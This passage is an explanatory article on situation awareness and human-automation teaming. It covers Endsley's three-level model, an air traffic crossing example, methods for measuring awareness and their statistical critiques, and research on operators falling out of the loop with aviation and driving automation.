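# Situation awareness and human-AI teaming: how decision support changes what operators understand

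## Situation awareness, mental models and decision support defined

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is present in a changing environment, what it means for their task, and what will happen next. The term seems to have started with military pilots. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, took it up in the 1980s and now apply it to air traffic control, power plants, ships, operating theatres and cars. In all these settings, the situation keeps changing whether or not the person in charge acts, so every decision relies on an understanding that is already going out of date.

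Operators now do much of this work with decision-support systems, software that gathers or interprets information, or recommends actions, for a person who remains responsible for the outcome. Such software usually makes routine work better or easier. It also does some of the looking and reasoning through which operators used to learn what was happening, which matters when the software stops, makes an error or is used in a case it wasn't built for.

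### The three levels

For some years, researchers produced more definitions of situation awareness than findings about it. In the first paper of Gilson, Garland and Koonce's *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (1994), a volume of conference proceedings, Lloyd Hitchcock collected several definitions, which described it as a kind of knowledge, a skill and even a "sixth sense". The definition that lasted came from Mica Endsley, an American engineer who published it in 1988 and built a full theory around it in 1995. She defines situation awareness as perceiving "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space" (level 1), comprehending "their meaning" (level 2) and projecting "their status in the near future" (level 3). The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research on people working with AI systems, still starts from the same wording.

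For example, two aircraft are cruising at the same altitude and at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute, on tracks that cross at right angles. Aircraft A is 40 nautical miles from the crossing point and aircraft B is 44. The controller has to keep them at least 5 nautical miles apart, the usual standard for traffic between airports according to *Conflict Detection*, an entry in SKYbrary, an online aviation safety reference.

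At level 1 the controller has taken in the two positions, speeds and altitudes. Nearly 60 miles lie between the aircraft and nothing looks wrong. At level 2 she has put the facts together. The altitudes match, the tracks cross and the distances to go are similar, so A and B are converging, which is precisely what her job is to notice. Level 3 is where the two will be, and here there is a sum to do. After t minutes A has 40 − 8t miles to run to the crossing point and B has 44 − 8t. Because the tracks meet at a right angle, Pythagoras gives the distance s between them:

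s² = (40 − 8t)² + (44 − 8t)²

Write m for the average of the two remaining distances, 42 − 8t. A then has m − 2 miles to go and B has m + 2, and the expression simplifies:

s² = (m − 2)² + (m + 2)² = 2m² + 8

The right-hand side is smallest when m is zero, at t = 42 ÷ 8 = 5.25 minutes. A is then 2 miles past the crossing point and B is 2 miles short of it, so they are √8, or about 2.8, miles apart. The same formula gives the deadline, when the distance drops below 5 miles. This happens once m² is less than 8.5, after about 4 minutes and 53 seconds.

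SKYbrary describes controllers scanning for aircraft at the same level, discarding the pairs that plainly cannot meet, and only then estimating the minimum distance for the rest. They make that estimate with rules of thumb rather than algebra. According to SKYbrary's *Vectoring Geometry*, if two aircraft cross at a right angle with equal speeds and no wind, their separation shrinks by a further 30 per cent after the first reaches the crossing point. B is 4 miles from that point when A reaches it, so the minimum separation is again 2.8 miles.

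Endsley's chapter in Gilson and colleagues restricts awareness to the parts of the environment that bear on the person's current task, so the relevant elements change as the task does. An aircraft far below A and B doesn't matter to the problem until somebody clears it to climb. The controller then has to consider every level it will pass through, whether it will reach its planned level before it leaves her airspace, and what happens in the next sector if it does not. Awareness also takes time to build, since a person needs several looks to judge speeds and trends.

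### Mental model, situation model, decision

An air traffic controller's mental model is her lasting knowledge of how traffic behaves. She knows, for example, that aircraft in level flight tend to hold their speed, that a strong wind changes speed over the ground, and that two crossing aircraft keep getting closer after the leading one has crossed. On shift, she uses this knowledge to form a situation model, which is her picture of the current traffic, including where aircraft are and which ones are converging. When she goes home for the night, she keeps her mental model but no longer has situation awareness of her sector. The National Academies make the same distinction, describing situation models as needing constant updating and mental models as more general and more static.

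In the chapter in Gilson and colleagues, Endsley explains how mental models produce situation awareness, using an account of learning that John Holland and three co-authors published in 1986. In this account, a mental model has two parts. A categorisation function maps things in the world onto types the person already knows, and a transition function describes how things of that type change over time. The controller matches two labels on her screen to the type "crossing pair, equal speeds", and the transition function predicts how the pair will move. When a prediction is wrong, she refines the categories or the transitions. When she lacks specific information, she uses defaults, such as the assumption that B will keep its present speed.

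With experience the matching becomes very fast, which reduces the load on working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate what they are thinking about. On fixed air routes, according to SKYbrary, an experienced controller often knows without calculating that an aircraft at one familiar point and an aircraft at another will conflict at a third. Free-route airspace, where aircraft fly more direct paths of their own choosing, removes these familiar conflict points. It generally has fewer conflicts, but they are harder to find because part of the controller's mental model no longer applies.

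The two kinds of model also go wrong in different ways. If B were 46 miles out rather than 44, it would be 6 miles away when A crosses. A trainee who believed that crossing aircraft are closest at that moment would leave the pair alone, but the aircraft would pass 4.2 miles apart. The trainee would have perceived every element correctly but had a faulty mental model. With B at 44 miles, an experienced controller might misread its speed as 420 knots. She would correctly project a closest distance of 6.8 miles from that speed and also leave the pair alone.

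Both of them have a complete and coherent situation model that is false. Endsley's chapter treats "situation model" and "situation awareness" as equivalent terms, but the misread speed is a reason to distinguish them. A situation model is the picture a person has, whatever its quality, and the person has situation awareness only to the extent that the picture is right about the things the job requires. Endsley also notes that people are more or less confident in their pictures, and that small shifts in confidence can change their decisions. But confidence helps only someone who has a reason to doubt, and misreading a number feels the same as reading it correctly.

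Deciding what to do is a further step, and a controller with excellent awareness can still decide badly. Suppose the controller understands the situation correctly and knows that A and B will pass 2.8 miles apart. Delaying B by about 23 seconds would be enough to keep them 5 miles apart, but delaying A by 30 seconds would bring both aircraft to the crossing point at the same instant. Similarly, turning B towards A's present position takes it safely behind A, whereas turning it the other way may, on the geometry in SKYbrary, only postpone the conflict.

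In the opposite case, people make a reasonable decision based on a false picture of the situation. A well-known example is from 1988, when the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, killing everyone on board. Endsley, relying on an analysis by the psychologist Gary Klein, attributes the error to the crew's belief that the approaching aircraft was hostile, not to their decision about how to respond to a hostile aircraft that ignored warnings.

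In practice, people often assess a situation and choose a response in a single step. Klein found that fire commanders rarely compared options; they identified the type of fire and knew from that how to respond. This is why Endsley gives situation awareness so much weight in fast-moving work. However, an outcome alone does not show whether someone's awareness was good or poor, and researchers still dispute how to measure situation awareness and whether it explains anything.

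### Four stages of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) supplied the vocabulary for describing what the machine does in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They start from the premise that automation changes what people do and does not simply replace it. They sort automation into four stages by the part of the work the machine does. The stages roughly follow the order in which a person would do the work.

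| Stage | What a tool would do with A and B | Step it takes from the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Highlights aircraft at the same altitude and dims the rest | Searching the screen for the traffic that matters (level 1) |
| Information analysis | Computes the 2.8-mile pass and marks both aircraft | Relating the two tracks and projecting them (levels 2 and 3) |
| Action selection | Recommends a turn that takes B behind A | Choosing which aircraft to move, and how |
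| Action implementation | Transmits the turn to B | Giving the instruction |

SKYbrary lists several control-room tools that support analysis, and they leave very different amounts of it to the controller. A range-and-bearing line measures the distance between two aircraft she has picked out, and she does the calculation herself. The Tactical Controller Tool does the calculation for her, but normally only for a pair she has chosen to check. Medium Term Conflict Detection runs by itself, compares trajectories and displays a warning. A controller who checks a pair with the Tactical Controller Tool has already noticed the two aircraft and suspected a problem. With Medium Term Conflict Detection, the warning may be the first thing that draws her attention to them.

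Some versions of the Tactical Controller Tool also suggest a turn, which takes them into action selection. With a "what-if" probe, the controller instead chooses an instruction herself, and the software does the projection, checking the instruction for conflicts before she issues it.

The four stages do not line up exactly with the three levels of awareness, because the stages describe work and the levels describe knowledge. A tool that recommends a turn need not hide any information about A and B, but it lets the controller accept the turn without working out that the aircraft would pass 2.8 miles apart, or even which would cross first. Experiments are needed to show whether controllers actually stop working these things out.

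### Degree of automation, and why it is only a ranking

A machine can have more or less authority within each stage. At the action-selection stage, a tool with little authority gives the controller a list of possible turns. One with more authority picks a turn and carries it out unless she vetoes it, and at the highest level the software decides alone. The level can be set independently at each stage. For example, software can handle all conflict detection while the controller works out every solution herself, or it can solve conflicts that only a person has found.

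Degree of automation combines stage and level in one ordering. Other things being equal, a system has a higher degree if it has more authority within the same stage, works at a later stage, or both. For our controller, the order from 0 to 4 might be: no tool; a calculator for pairs she selects; automatic detection of all pairs; automatic detection with a recommended turn; and automatic detection with a turn that goes out unless she objects. These numbers show only the order. The step from 2 to 3 may be far bigger than the step from 1 to 2, so it would be wrong to call system 4 twice as automated as system 2. Ranks also cannot be compared across experiments, because the second-ranked system in one laboratory may be quite different from the second-ranked system in another.

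Some pairs of systems cannot be ranked by how automated they are. For example, one system might check every pair of aircraft automatically and warn of each conflict, but give no advice. Another might detect nothing, but offer a few possible turns once the controller has found a conflict and pointed to it. The warning system has more authority than the advisory system, but at an earlier stage. Ranking them would require a way to weigh finding conflicts against solving them, and nobody has one. The first system could also leave a controller out of practice at finding conflicts, and the second at solving them, a difference that a single number for "amount of automation" would hide.

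The automatic detection can miss A and B even if nothing breaks. Pilots leave their planned routes to avoid storms, and SKYbrary warns that support tools become less useful if the controller does not enter the change. Suppose B is on such a detour and the controller has not entered it. The software is still calculating for B's old route, so no warning appears, though every level 1 element is still on the screen. Endsley, in Gilson and colleagues, expected trouble at this point because operators who no longer work actively with information may be less likely to keep up their awareness, and so may monitor poorly and take over badly. With a little under five minutes before A and B are too close, what does the controller still know about them?

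## How situation awareness is measured, and whether it explains anything

The simplest way to find out what the controller knows about aircraft A and B is to ask her, but asking also alerts her that they might matter. Researchers have developed several methods to avoid this problem, and their results depend on which one they choose. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) reports that new systems are often required to maintain or improve situation awareness, but testers have no standard method for quantifying it.

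### Freezing the simulation

Endsley introduced the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) in 1988 to test operators in a simulator. Experimenters first analyse the goals of the job to list what an operator needs to know, then turn the list into questions at all three levels of situation awareness. During a run, at a moment the operator can't predict, they stop the simulation and blank the displays. The operator answers a set of questions from memory, and the run resumes. Experimenters compare the answers with the simulator's record of that moment.

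Suppose researchers freeze the simulation when A is 40 nautical miles from the crossing point and B is 44. B is on the detour, which nobody has entered into the software, so the software has given no warning. The controller then answers ten questions.

| Level | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1, perception | Altitude of A? Altitude of B? Position of A? Position of B? Speed of B? | 5 of 5 |
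| 2, comprehension | Are A and B at the same altitude? Do their present tracks cross? Is B on its planned route? | 3 of 3 |
| 3, projection | Which will reach the crossing point first? If nobody acts, will they pass within 5 miles of each other? | 1 of 2 |

She scores 9 out of 10. She gets only the last question wrong, answering "no" although the aircraft will be too close in just under five minutes. She may have answered "no" because she expected the software to warn her.

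A second controller has forgotten both altitudes, B's speed and A's exact position, but she remembers that the two aircraft are at the same altitude and heading for a conflict. She scores 6 out of 10 and will turn B in time. The first controller, who is about to let the aircraft come too close, has much better situation awareness by total score. Separate scores for each level of situation awareness would help, but only if the experimenters had asked about this pair.

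Smith, Endsley (Tristan, not Mica) and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, used a version of this method with a simulated aircraft. They froze a 24-minute flight twelve times and each time asked 18 yes-or-no questions, six per level, from a bank of 91. One level 1 question was whether a fuel pump was on. At level 2 they might ask whether a tank was filling or emptying, and at level 3 whether it would breach its limit in the next 30 seconds.

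Smith and colleagues corrected for question difficulty. They gave one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, then subtracted the proportion of all participants who had got that question right. This removes the advantage of drawing easy questions, but it doesn't give important questions more weight. A wrong answer still scores one point less than a right one, whether the question concerns a pump or an imminent failure.

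Guessing is also a problem with yes-or-no questions. Participants averaged 4.87 correct answers out of 6 per level, which someone who knew about 62 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest would score on average. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this format probably made their measure noisier.

SAGAT also tests memory for things an operator may not need to remember, since a controller can normally read an altitude off her screen. Someone also has to decide what the right answers are. Lloyd Hitchcock, in his paper in Gilson and colleagues, was uneasy about scoring an operator's understanding of a situation against the experimenter's, as if the experimenter's were the truth. He pointed out that even an aircraft's altitude may mean its height above the ground or above sea level. He still thought such measures useful, because Endsley had shown that they were associated with success in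 aerial combat.

### Leaving the displays on

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Francis Durso and colleagues developed in the 1990s, avoids the memory problem. The experimenter signals that a question is waiting, the controller accepts it when she has a moment, and she answers with all her displays in view. Her situation awareness is measured by how long she takes to answer. A fast answer suggests that she already knew the information or knew exactly where to find it, and knowing where to find it is often enough for a controller.

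But the question can create the awareness it is supposed to measure. Suppose the experimenter asks our first controller whether A and B will pass within 5 miles of each other. She can look at the screen, see the crossing tracks, estimate the distance and correctly answer "yes" after eight seconds. The experimenter records a slow answer, but a controller who already knew of the conflict could have been just as slow because she was busy or careful. The question has also alerted our controller to a conflict she had missed, so what she does next no longer shows how she would have performed without the question.

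Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared SAGAT with SPAM. One criterion was sensitivity, meaning whether a measure detects expected differences in awareness, such as those between trained and untrained people.

Endsley was comparing a method of her own with its rivals. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) point out in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* that she counted a paper in a measure's favour if at least one of its results was statistically significant, however many were not. A measure could therefore look more sensitive just because the researchers using it had made more comparisons.

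### Asking people to rate themselves

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, needs neither a simulator nor an interruption. R. M. Taylor developed it around 1990 for the design of aircrew systems. After a task, people rate ten items. Three concern the demands of the situation, such as its complexity. Four concern the supply of attention, such as concentration and spare mental capacity, and three concern understanding, such as the quality of the information. The overall score adds up the items and subtracts demand:

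SART = understanding + supply − demand

On a ten-point scale, the first controller, who thinks nothing is wrong, might rate each understanding item at 8, each supply item at 7 and each demand item at 3. Her score is 24 + 28 − 9 = 43. The second controller, who has a conflict to solve, might give the same ratings for understanding and supply but rate each demand item at 6, for a score of 34. Again the controller who missed the conflict scores higher, because she can't report what she doesn't know, and not knowing it makes her task feel easier.

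Researchers studying how people supervise automated vehicles still rely on self-ratings. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people monitor a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone while up to three other vehicles closed in. Participants used screens alone, a vibrating vest alone, or both. In the drone task, the mean SART self-rating was 15.98 with screens alone and 21.52 with the vest alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that vibrations alone are sufficient for hazard awareness.

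The 5.54-point SART gain in the drone task calls for more caution, because 3.27 points of it come from lower ratings of demand, with 1.95 from higher ratings of understanding and 0.32 from supply. People with no screens to search may well find a situation less demanding whether or not they know where the drones are. The demand ratings also correlated with scores on a standard workload questionnaire, at between 0.55 and 0.90 across the six conditions, so SART may partly measure how hard people felt they were working.

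After every trial, participants also reported the number, positions and order of the approaching vehicles. These reports could have provided the objective check the study needed, but the paper gives no figures for their accuracy. We therefore do not know whether people were better informed with the vest or only felt that they were. Someone who mistook a drone overhead for one below could have given the same ratings as someone who got it right.

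### Inferring awareness from behaviour

Experimenters can also watch what people do instead of asking them questions. They might make an aircraft drift from its assigned altitude, then time how long the controller takes to challenge the pilot. This method works in a realistic task and doesn't depend on the controller's memory or self-knowledge. A quick challenge is good evidence that she noticed the drift, but a slow one is harder to interpret because she may have seen it at once and dealt with something more urgent first.

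Errors are even more ambiguous. If A and B come too close, the controller may have missed the conflict, or seen it and chosen a bad turn. If they stay apart, she may have understood the situation, or software may have resolved the conflict for her. In a report for the US Army, *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making*, Roth, Klein and colleagues (2022) recommend using several complementary measures and testing with difficult and unusual scenarios. This seems sensible, since each method would score our two controllers so differently.

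### Estimating awareness from the body

None of these methods can follow awareness continuously during real work. Sensors on the operator's body might, and software could then respond, for instance by adding a predictive display when projection gets worse. Smith and colleagues designed their freeze study to test this idea. Their 31 participants managed fuel, radios, gauges and an unreliable autopilot while sensors recorded eye movements, electrical activity in the brain (EEG), blood oxygen in the frontal lobe, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance. Only seven had flown an aircraft.

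The researchers then built statistical models to predict the freeze scores from the recordings. They report accuracy as Q², the share of the variation in scores that a model predicts in data not used to train it. A Q² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model does no better than always guessing the average.

| Model | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
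| One model using all recordings | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Separate predictions from six sensors, combined | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| EEG and eye tracking only, combined | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

The recordings contain some information about awareness. The combined six-sensor models' predictions of the total score were off by an average of 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 0.82 when the researchers shuffled the scores so that they no longer matched the recordings. EEG and eye tracking provided most of the useful information, which matters because few operators would work a shift wearing all six sensors.

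However, the test was probably too easy. Every participant contributed data to both training and testing, so the results don't show how well the models would work on a new operator. Each score was also an average over three neighbouring freezes, so a score held back for testing could share answers with scores used in training. Shuffling the scores breaks both connections, so the comparison with shuffled scores can't rule out that these connections helped the models.

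Smith and colleagues themselves say that the models may not yet be accurate enough for use in real time. The models are also limited because they are trained to reproduce freeze scores. Even with better sensors, a perfect model would still give our first controller 9 out of 10.

### How well awareness predicts performance

If situation awareness matters as much as Endsley's theory implies, people who score well on these measures should do their jobs better. In her 2021 review, Endsley reported average correlations with performance of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. (A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) These correlations would be impressive for a psychological measure.

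Bakdash and colleagues went back to the papers and found that Endsley had averaged only the correlations that were positive and statistically significant, or nearly so. Her reason was that "not all SA is relevant to all performance measures". That is true, since knowing about one pair of aircraft won't help a controller with a conflict at the other end of the sector. But Endsley judged relevance after seeing the results, and counted correlations as relevant because they were significant.

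When samples are small, including only correlations that are significant or nearly so largely determines the average. The median sample was 24 people. At that size, a correlation must be about 0.27 to count as nearly significant on the test Endsley used, and about 0.34 to be significant. The average of the correlations that pass would therefore be at least about 0.27, even if awareness and performance were unrelated.

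Endsley also gave each paper a score for "predictiveness", and a single significant correlation was enough for full marks. Bakdash and colleagues calculated that if the true correlation is 0.29, a study of 24 people has a 41 per cent chance of finding it significant in one test. With three independent tests, the chance of at least one significant result, and so of full marks, rises to about 79 per cent (1 − 0.59³).

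Including all 241 correlations from 38 of the papers lowered the average to 0.29. More than half of these correlations were not statistically significant. Even 0.29 may be too high, because 14 of the papers mentioned another 139 results without giving enough detail to include them, usually because the results weren't significant.

Bakdash (2021) and five co-authors followed this with a full meta-analysis of 678 correlations from 77 papers, covering ten measures. The average correlation between awareness and performance was 0.26. If both scores follow a bell curve, a person with above-average awareness has about a 58 per cent chance of above-average performance, compared with 50 per cent if there were no relationship and 65 per cent at Endsley's 0.46. A more recent meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), pooled 87 studies and also describes the relationship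 as positive and moderate.

Defenders of the concept can reply that poor measurement hides a stronger relationship. If half the variation in both the awareness score and the performance score were noise, a true correlation of 0.52 would show up as 0.26. A simple correlation can also understate the relationship if it is curved. *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat* (Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues, 2021) reports a curved relationship between team awareness and performance.

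Both points are reasonable, but they defend the concept by conceding that its measures predict performance poorly. The variation between results is a bigger practical problem than the low average. Bakdash gives a plausible range of −0.15 to 0.60 for individual correlations, so in some tasks higher awareness scores may go with performance that is no better, or slightly worse. A designer whose new display raises SAGAT scores still has to check whether people perform better with it.

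### The charge of circularity

Some critics object to the way people use the concept as an explanation. John Flach raised the problem in *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution* (1995), and Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel pressed it further in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004). Applied to our controller, the reasoning they attack runs as follows:

1. The controller let A and B come within 5 miles of each other.
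2. A controller who was aware of the conflict would have prevented it.
3. Therefore, she had lost situation awareness.
4. She let the aircraft come too close because she had lost situation awareness.

If the only evidence that a controller lost situation awareness is that she let two aircraft come too close, we learn nothing new by saying that lost awareness caused the error. This explanation assumes that every such error proves lost awareness. But she may have seen the conflict and chosen the wrong turn, or the pilot may have misheard her instruction. If we rule out these possibilities in advance, no error could ever show that the explanation is wrong.

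In *Situation awareness measurement*, Salmon cites cases of friendly fire from the 2003 war in Iraq, including one in which an American Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado, and suggests that a lack of awareness may contribute to such incidents. This is a reasonable hypothesis, and Salmon uses it to argue for better measurement, but treating the shooting itself as proof of poor awareness would be circular. Accident investigators may be tempted to reason this way because they know the outcome before they ask what the crew understood.

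Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who had earlier set out the four stages of automation, answered the critics in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). They argue that awareness is distinct from choice and performance, and that researchers can measure it separately by comparing what an operator believes with the actual situation. For example, a controller's belief about where two aircraft are heading is true or false regardless of what she does next.

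This reply succeeds against the argument as stated above. Suppose the simulation is frozen five minutes before the conflict, and the controller says she expects the aircraft to pass safely. If she then fails to act, we have evidence of her false belief that doesn't come from the error. If she had answered correctly and still failed to act, we would have to look for another explanation. Even the weak correlations between awareness and performance help Parasuraman and his co-authors, because the two would match almost perfectly if awareness were just another name for good performance.

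But the reply works only for studies that measure awareness separately from performance, and many don't. Bakdash and colleagues note that researchers sometimes use awareness as a stand-in for performance and occasionally define it as task performance. A study that counts missed conflicts as lost awareness, and then reports that lost awareness predicts missed conflicts, is circular. Endsley's selection of significant correlations has a similar effect on a whole literature, because results that count against the theory are excluded as irrelevant. Researchers also dispute the awareness measure in a nuclear simulator study that is central to the debate about automation failure.

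Even a good independent measure of situation awareness can't show by itself whether awareness improves performance. Skilled controllers may know more about their traffic and also handle it better, without their knowledge at any given moment being the cause. To test whether it is, an experimenter has to change what comparable people know and see whether their performance changes too. Experiments that give a decision aid to only one of two groups come close to this, but the aid also changes how hard people work and how much of the task they practise.

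## Why operators lose track while automation works well

A controller can lose track of aircraft A and B while her conflict-detection tool is working well. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who have been supervising automation become less able to notice a failure and take over. Some of the loss comes from skills that fade over years, but a controller can lose awareness of the current situation within minutes or hours, even if she could have handled the same traffic by hand at the start of her shift.

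In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a presentation to the Royal Aeronautical Society, Endsley attributes operators' loss of situation awareness to poor monitoring, changes in feedback, and a shift from active to passive information processing. These causes often occur together, but they have different signs and need different remedies. For example, a rest break helps a controller whose attention is flagging, but not one whose display no longer shows the information she needs.

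### Vigilance, complacency and competing tasks

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare and unpredictable, falls with time even in people who are trying hard. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) cites several studies in which people could not sustain it efficiently for hours. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014), a review of driving automation, describes a test-track study in which 30 people rode in an automated car. Eight fell asleep, although the experimenters had told everyone that the steering might fail and that they would have to take over. When the steering wheel suddenly turned by itself, the median response took about a second, but some people took more than five, especially after an hour of driving.

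The best evidence of falling vigilance is a decline over time even when the person is looking in the right place and has nothing else to do. Falling vigilance damages level 1 because the operator fails to register a signal that she would have understood. Evidence from cars that steer themselves under the driver's supervision is mixed. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) found three studies in which reactions to a test signal slowed more over time with automation than without it, and two with signs of the opposite.

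Complacency concerns how often the operator checks. MITRE's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021) quotes the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which traces complacency to "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". It is hard to judge when the assumption is unjustified. Suppose the controller's tool misses one conflict in 1,000 and she has 20 conflicts a shift, so the tool misses one about once in 50 shifts. If she rechecks one pair in ten and overlooks A and B, she may have been complacent, or she may have spent her time sensibly on other aircraft and been unlucky.

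To show that an operator is complacent, a researcher has to record how often the operator checks and compare that with a rate worked out beforehand from the tool's reliability and how serious a miss would be. A single missed failure is weak evidence of complacency. Complacency again harms level 1 situation awareness (perception), because the operator's knowledge of the values she doesn't check goes out of date and she assumes that all is well.

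Raja Parasuraman and colleagues gave non-pilots a simulated flight task. As Gouraud and colleagues describe it, participants detected over 70 per cent of engine problems when they monitored the engines themselves. When automation monitored the engines while they steered and managed fuel by hand, they caught far fewer of its failures. Participants who only supervised the automation showed no such drop. Competing tasks therefore explain the result at least as well as complacency does, although researchers often cite the experiment as the first evidence of complacency.

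These participants could still watch the engines, but they had turned their attention to the tasks that only they could do. Operators lose level 1 awareness of whatever they stop looking at. Removing those other tasks is a good test of this mechanism, and so is tracking eye movements. The detection rate doesn't show whether the participants were wrong to look elsewhere, because that depends on what they would have lost by neglecting the steering and the fuel.

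### Lost feedback and wandering thoughts

An operator may also look in the right place at the right time and find that the information is no longer there. When the controller tells B's pilot to turn, the pilot reads the instruction back, so she knows he heard it correctly. If software sends the turn as a text message and displays only the new heading, she loses that confirmation. This reduces her level 1 awareness first and then her level 2 awareness, because if B stays on its old heading, she can no longer tell whether the pilot is slow or never got the message.

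Automation can also add feedback. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car in front, and de Winter and colleagues mention an on-road study in which drivers valued feeling the car begin to slow, because it drew their attention to the developing conflict. A simulator that doesn't move would remove this cue, so it might make the system look worse for awareness than it is. An experimenter can test whether missing feedback is the problem by restoring the cue, changing nothing else and checking whether awareness recovers.

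Mind wandering, or thinking about something unrelated to the task, is harder to detect because the eyes can stay on the screen. In the studies that Gouraud and colleagues review, it takes up between 24 and 60 per cent of people's time. In one of them, Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler had pilots fly the approach to landing in a simulator and asked them at set times what they were thinking about. With more automation, pilots who had no interaction with the system were more likely to be thinking about unrelated matters when they could have been planning the rest of the flight, so they mostly gave up projection, at level 3.

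Mind wandering can also weaken perception. People whose minds are wandering detect fewer signals, and brain recordings show more of the alpha waves that accompany the suppression of sensory information. Gouraud and colleagues suggest a cycle in which a person who takes in less builds a poorer situation model, so the situation makes less sense and holds her attention less well, and she takes in even less. This idea comes largely from studies of reading, so its extension to operators is a hypothesis.

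Asking people what they are thinking about is still the most direct test of mind wandering, but it depends on their noticing and admitting that their minds had wandered. It also doesn't show whether a controller's mind wanders because she trusts the tool, or whether she comes to rely on the tool because her mind has wandered.

### From deciding to watching

The controller may still understand less than when she solved the conflicts herself, even if she is alert, checks as often as she should, has no other work, sees everything she used to see and thinks only about traffic. This is because when software chooses B's turn, she no longer has to work out how the two tracks relate.

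Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this idea in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They compared five levels of control in a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored knowledge to a problem as a specialist would.

| Level of control | Expert system | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Gives no help | Decides and acts |
| Decision support | Recommends | Decides and acts |
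| Consensual | Chooses, then waits for approval | Approves or refuses |
| Monitored | Chooses and acts unless stopped | Can veto |
| Full automation | Chooses and acts | Watches |

The experimenters measured awareness and then made the expert system fail, so that people had to decide for themselves. People who had worked with the automation perceived the basic facts about as well as those who had worked manually, but they understood less of what the facts meant for the task. They also took longer to decide after the failure. Both effects were greater under full automation than when people kept a part in the decision.

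Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause of the lower awareness. The pattern of scores supports this conclusion, because if participants had stopped looking, or if their displays had shown them less, they should have done worse on the basic facts too.

The slower decisions are harder to explain. People in the manual condition had been practising the decisions all along, while those under full automation had only watched. Some of the delay may reflect this lack of recent practice, or surprise that the expert system had failed.

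Studies of air traffic controllers suggest the same. Gouraud and colleagues cite one in which controllers who passively watched recorded traffic were poor at detecting conflicts. In another, passive controllers were slower to answer questions about the traffic and remembered less of it as it grew heavier. However, falling vigilance could also explain both results. To distinguish passive processing from falling vigilance, researchers have to show that people know the facts but have missed their meaning.

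Handing over a decision doesn't always reduce awareness. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment in which 30 people performed a simulated control task and had higher awareness when the automation selected among the options. But they recovered worse from a failure if the automation had been carrying out the actions. Perhaps people who didn't have to choose had more time to study the situation, in which case it matters how they use that time.

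### What drivers do with the attention they get back

The clearest answer so far comes from driving. Drivers using adaptive cruise control still have to steer, so they need to look at the road at least every three seconds or so. Systems that also steer, which de Winter and colleagues group as highly automated driving, remove that need.

Their meta-analysis shows how much attention this frees. Across 32 studies, drivers rated their workload at an average of 43.5 per cent of the maximum when driving manually, 38.6 per cent with adaptive cruise control and 22.7 per cent with highly automated driving. In 12 studies, drivers worked at their own pace through a task on an in-car display. They completed 12 per cent more of it with adaptive cruise control than in manual driving, and 161 per cent more with highly automated driving.

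De Winter and colleagues reviewed the awareness results study by study because the studies had measured awareness in too many ways to pool. Some studies found that awareness improved with automation. In a simulator experiment with nine people in each group, drivers with adaptive cruise control scored 83 per cent on SAGAT, compared with 68 per cent for manual drivers. In another experiment, 12 people in a real military vehicle were told to look out for objects such as barrels and cones. They spotted 47 per cent of the objects when the vehicle followed a convoy automatically and 39 per cent when they drove it themselves.

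Other studies found that situation awareness declined with automation. In one, experimenters gave six people visual tasks that took their eyes off the road, then made sheep and police cars appear at the roadside. On average, 63 per cent of participants spotted them in the automated car, compared with 77 per cent in manual driving.

De Winter and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to how drivers use the freedom automation gives them. Drivers who look around can reach what the researchers call "super situation awareness", while those who read a magazine know less about the situation than they would if they were driving. This explanation fits the results well, but most drivers have no one instructing them to watch for objects such as barrels. In one simulator study, people used a DVD player for 32.5 per cent of the time in a highly automated car and 2.6 per cent in manual driving.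 On a test track, six of 12 drivers texted or sent emails during a drive of up to two hours.

Drivers using automation may react more slowly than manual drivers even after they look back at the road. In another simulator study, a wild animal that the car's sensors had not detected ran into the road. After first glancing at the danger, the 13 drivers took 1.51 seconds to brake in highly automated driving and 0.94 seconds in manual driving. With automation, they may have been slower to understand what they saw, or they may have understood it at once but waited for the car to brake or had further to move a foot.

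Vasta and Biondi studied only partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must supervise it at all times. They combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants. They expressed differences from manual driving in standard deviations, with 0.2 considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Outcome | With partial automation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 0.04 lower | 0.15 lower to 0.08 higher |
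| Looking away from the road | 0.51 more | 0.29 to 0.73 more |
| Side tasks, all studies | 0.28 more | 0.05 to 0.51 more |
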